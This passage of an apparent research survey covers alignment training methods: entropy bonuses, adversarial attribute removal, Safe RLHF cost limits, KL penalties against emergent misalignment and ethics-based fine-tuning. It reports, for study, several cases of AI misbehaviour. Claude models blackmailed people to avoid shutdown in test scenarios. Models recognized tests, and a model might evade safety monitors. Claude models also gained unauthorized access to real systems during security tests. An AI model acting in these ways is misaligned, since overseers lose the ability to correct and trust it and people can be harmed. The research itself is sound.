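Entropy increases with variety in wording as well as in method. Suppose a model always solves a problem the same way but picks evenly among four synonyms at ten points in the answer. Its entropy is 10 ln 4, or 13.9 nats per answer. A second model that picks evenly between two methods, and always words each one the same way, has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, even though it has two solutions instead of one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) therefore also uses semantic entropy, which is calculated after grouping answers by meaning.

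Jin and colleagues measured the diversity of answers directly and found that it rose and fell with entropy. It is less clear whether more diverse answers lead to more solved problems. A common test is pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 attempts is correct. On mathematics benchmarks, its rank correlation with entropy ranged from 0.13 for the 2024 AIME to 0.59 for AMC 2023. On coding problems it was −0.19, and the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89. These figures compare a model with itself at different stages of training, when much else was also changing, so they cannot establish the effect of entropy.

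Comparisons between methods give no simple ranking. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its seven-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems on a single attempt. DAPO had the best single-attempt score at that size, 77.2%, but its pass@64 of 92.6% was lower than KL-Cov's 94.0%. Jiang and colleagues' method had the best majority-vote score on the 2024 AIME, although some other methods solved slightly more of the problems when allowed 256 attempts. Cui and colleagues, whose methods can set entropy at almost any level, saw no relation between the level they chose and the score.

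The bonus may still be useful for calibration. Training with GRPO made Jin and colleagues' model overconfident, raising the probability of wrong answers along with right ones and narrowing the gap between them. Entropy bonuses with coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced this effect, and a negative coefficient made it worse. In a July 2026 review, Taricco links token entropy in RLVR to calibration, diversity and collapse, among other issues, whereas in classical reinforcement learning the entropy term is used to encourage exploration and smooth the policy's improvement.

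Developers remain divided over whether to keep an entropy bonus. Jujie He and colleagues kept one, with an automatically adjusted coefficient, in their 2025 recipe for the Skywork-OR1 reasoning models, and Jin and colleagues borrowed their adjustment rule. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) also defends the bonus. It attributes the bonus's poor record to fixed coefficients and argues that problems of different difficulty need different amounts of exploration. Cui and colleagues observed in May 2025 that most recent recipes, including DAPO, left the bonus out. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in that training library's documentation, supplies ready-made scripts for the substitutes Cui and colleagues developed.

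The substitutes can fail badly too. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required form dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, and almost none remained once nearly every attempt failed, so the model never recovered.

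Verma's handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Clip-Cov over a global entropy bonus but describes similar limits. In one run with Clip-Cov, early gains were followed by a collapse in answer length. A run without it kept its entropy while accuracy fluctuated, and in other runs low entropy accompanied real improvement. Verma advises reading entropy only alongside scores on held-out problems.

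## Constraints used for alignment, tested against the property they are for (2018–2026)

When an entropy bonus does more harm than good, the harm is soon visible in scores on a mathematics benchmark. Constraints meant to make a model fair or harmless are harder to check, because a model can do its main task well without being either. Often the only evidence that such a constraint worked is a low value of the quantity that training minimized, so someone has to measure fairness or harmlessness separately.

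### Hiding an attribute from a detector

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran such a check on a penalty that a learned detector computes. A program that screens job applications should ignore an applicant's race, but leaving race out of the data does not help if the applicant's wording gives it away. Adversarial training was a popular remedy. An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers. One classifier uses the numbers for the intended task, and another, the adversary, uses them to predict the protected attribute. The adversary trains to predict well, while the encoder trains to minimize

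L_task − λL_adversary,

where each L is a classifier's loss and λ is the coefficient. Training therefore penalizes the adversary's success. The target property is an encoding from which nobody can recover the attribute.

In the main experiment, the task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, and the attribute was the tweeter's race, which the dataset's creators estimated from location and wording. Both groups were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. After 50 epochs the adversary scored 49.0%, which looked like complete success. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. It scored 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

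The table gives percentage accuracy for the fresh classifier and the main task, using encoders trained without and with an adversary. The second task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user.

| Task and attribute | Attribute, no adversary | Attribute, adversary | Task, no adversary | Task, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 | 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |
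| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 | 72.5 |

The penalty removed more than half of the fresh classifier's advantage over guessing on the emoji task, but only about a sixth for gender. The adversary scored around 50% in every case, so its score did not reflect these differences.

This can happen because the encoder is trained only against the current version of the adversary. In an extreme case, the encoder could record the attribute as +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and swap the signs each time the adversary learned them. The adversary would be right about half the time, but a classifier trained on any frozen version of the encoder would always be right.

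Elazar and Goldberg ruled out overfitting because fresh classifiers could also recover the attributes from the adversary's own training tweets, with 58% to 64% accuracy. They suspected that rare words appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to mask them, since the tweets that fresh classifiers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the others.

Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. With five adversaries at once, the fresh classifier's accuracy on the emoji task fell to 54.8%. Tripling λ raised it to 60.2%, and with λ at 5 the encoder could no longer learn the task. Elazar and Goldberg advise developers never to rely on the adversary's score, and point out that an earlier paper on private text representations had reported only that score. A language model trained against a safety monitor could likewise learn to evade the monitor while keeping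 the behaviour it was meant to detect.

### A limit on average cost

Another approach is to set an explicit limit on harm. *Safe RLHF* (2023), by Dai and colleagues, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. According to *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the cost model is trained to rank pairs of answers by safety, and also to give unsafe answers positive costs and safe ones negative costs. The loss term for the second task is −ln σ(c) for an unsafe answer and −ln σ(−c) for a safe one, so σ(c) is roughly the predicted probability that an answer with cost c is unsafe. This probability is 5% at a cost of −3, 50% at 0 and almost 100% at 20.

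Apart from the usual KL penalty, training maximizes E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ d, where d is the limit. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) sets out, the program does this by maximizing

E[r − λ(c − d)]

and adjusting λ by the Lagrangian method that Ramirez and colleagues used for their classifier. Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a moving average of the cost model's outputs.

The average cost can meet the limit even when some answers are harmful. If nine answers have a cost of −3 and a tenth has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which satisfies a limit of zero. Because the average is below the limit, λ falls, which weakens the penalty on the harmful answer. At these costs, up to 13% of answers can be harmful before the average exceeds the limit. Making the safe answers even safer, at −6, raises this to 23%, though it does nothing for the people who receive the harmful ones.

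Limiting the average predicted probability of harm would be stricter, because no answer can count for less than 0 or more than 1. In the ten-prompt example that average is 14%, so a 5% limit would rule the example out. But a model could still meet that limit while giving dangerous advice on every question about one drug, if it answered nearly everything else safely.

A per-prompt constraint would require the average cost of the answers to each prompt x to stay below d, with a separate multiplier λ(x) for each prompt. Low costs on other prompts could then no longer offset a high cost on the question about the drug. However, if the model answers one prompt ten times, with nine answers at −3 and one at 20, that prompt's average is again −0.7. Only a limit on individual answers prevents this offsetting, and training can enforce any of these limits only on the prompts it uses.

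Some later methods replace the average constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two by Chittepu and colleagues. HC-RLHF (2025) uses a safety guarantee that should hold with high probability, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs through "distributional dominance". In the standard form of dominance, the share of answers above any cost must not exceed the share in a comparison distribution, so nine very safe answers cannot offset a harmful one. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the original method to models that also take images, kept the moving average.

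All these constraints depend on the cost model. If the model gives a dangerous answer a cost of −3, that answer satisfies even a limit applied to each answer individually. In a separate test, people, or a judge that did not supply the training costs, would count the harmful answers for each kind of prompt.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday question. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models want to prevent this without blocking ordinary customization.

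Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) tested a KL penalty and several alternatives while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The penalty was 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the fine-tuning examples. To measure alignment separately, they asked each model open-ended questions unrelated to its training, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for alignment and coherence.

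Two further tests measured how much the defences reduced learning. One redefined arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication, and the other asked questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The first three columns of figures are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the last two are the percentages of correct answers after fine-tuning on these two tests' tasks.

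| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions | Redefined operators | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 34.0 | 41.6 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 44.6 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 | 48.8 |
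| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| Selected extra data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | 35.7 | 40.3 |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment, the property it was meant to control, by 90% to 92% on every dataset and kept the answers coherent. This is consistent with the earlier results on how much harm a small KL budget allows, because those concern policies that gain reward by misbehaving. Here the fine-tuning examples train the model to behave badly in only one subject, and the general misbehaviour is a side effect that the penalty can suppress with little effect on the main objective.

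The "feature distance" method, which penalizes differences between the two models' internal activations, did not change misalignment at the chosen coefficient. Staying close to a safe model helped under only one of the two measures of closeness.

The KL penalty also cut misaligned answers in the trained subject by almost half. Kaczér and colleagues count this as lost learning, though a company might want its model to give bad medical advice less often. The loss is clearer in the task with redefined operators, where the model learned nothing with the penalty. It learned the Faroese task slightly better with the penalty than without it. In a reinforcement-learning test on school mathematics, a three-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 87.7% with the penalty and to 90.7% without it.

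In principle, a model can still learn an unfamiliar task under the penalty. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct token a probability of one in a million, and let p be its probability after fine-tuning. The loss −ln p + 0.1 KL is then lowest at p = 0.69. But an answer that needs several such tokens in a row would often be wrong, and training may never reach the minimum. A smaller coefficient might have let the model learn the operators but also allowed more misalignment.

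Selected extra data gave the best compromise. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% ordinary instruction examples, chosen because an aligned model predicted the answers much better than deliberately misaligned models did. They left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. The persona vector is a direction in the model's activations associated with evil behaviour. Adding it during fine-tuning means that the weights do not need to shift that way. It prevented misalignment slightly better than the extra data, but in the mathematics test it stopped the model from improving. The inoculation prompt, which tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant, was much weaker at this size but effective in a 32-billion-parameter model.

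Most of these scores come from single runs, and the general test had only 24 questions (eight, each in three formats). The protection may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which a little more training without the KL penalty was enough for misalignment to spread.

### Teaching cases, reasons and principles

Developers also try to align a model by choosing its training data. This only loosely resembles weight decay or a KL penalty, because good examples are part of the main objective and there is no coefficient or penalized number. When such training fails, it is usually because the model learned little beyond the examples. Developers still face the same question of whether the score that training improves reflects the property they want.

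Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Their main test used honeypots, invented scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They also ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour.

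Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios like those in a honeypot test, which tempts the model to misbehave. The assistant in the training data always resisted, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction, such as to act openly and within established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In these answers the assistant still resisted but more often explained its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and training on nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

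Training on cases like the blackmail test did not reduce misalignment on the separate audit measures. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make matters worse by spoiling a test that used to detect the problem. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods. Neel Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* used Anthropic's research on Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognize tests as a case study. A model that recognizes a test may behave better there than elsewhere, a problem that does not arise in experiments on weight decay.

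In the best training set, users described their own ethical dilemmas, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The assistant faced no temptations itself. This set matched the largest set of test-like cases on the honeypots while using one twenty-eighth as much text, and it gave the best overall result on the audit.

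The change of subject alone does not explain the improvement. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Among the test-like cases, too, the assistant's choices stayed the same while the explanations changed. These comparisons support the claim that reasons matter, though rewriting can also improve an answer in other ways.

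Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, before any training on conversations. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks, and audit scores also stayed higher. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it.

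Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, offer an economic theory of when training carries over. A principal prescribes an agent's actions in some situations. The agent then adopts a new bias that minimizes a weighted average of its losses under the old and new biases, and acts on the new one wherever it had no training. Take a simple case with squared losses, equal weights and two equally common situations, only one of them trained. The agent prefers action 1 in both and the principal wants 0. If the principal prescribes a, the new bias b minimizes

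(a − b)² + (b − 1)²,

which gives b = (1 + a)/2. Prescribing 0, the action the principal wants, moves the untrained behaviour only halfway, to 0.5. Prescribing −0.2 moves it to 0.4 and reduces the principal's total loss from 0.25 to 0.20, so some overcorrection pays.

The calculation assumes that the same bias applies in both situations. If the agent can have a separate bias in each, it keeps its old preference wherever it had no training. Gao and Wolitzky show more generally that generalization has no value when any pattern of biases is possible. Teaching principles might help by leading a model to treat many situations alike, but the theory does not measure how far a real network does so.

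Removing bad examples can be as unreliable as adding good ones. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) traced unwanted behaviour in a version of Google's Gemini that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the examples did not remove the model's confusion about dates or its tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, but replacing the answers with ones written by another model removed both. Much of the behaviour had apparently come from the model that wrote the original answers, even where those answers contained nothing obvious for a filter to catch.

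Training aimed at a benchmark can also produce improvements that hold elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The agents worked to improve scores on public benchmarks for safety, which can lead to the narrow fixes that Kutasov and colleagues warn about. But the best methods also reduced the failures on a held-out benchmark, in conversational audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving general ability. They beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that the audits are proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

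Narrow generalization was still a concern at Anthropic in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character may affect only a few kinds of situation. Lindsey also expects audits that read a model's written reasoning to become less reliable as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

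Real incidents had already revealed failures that training had not removed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems three times during security tests, and in August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5 in its own test. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models.
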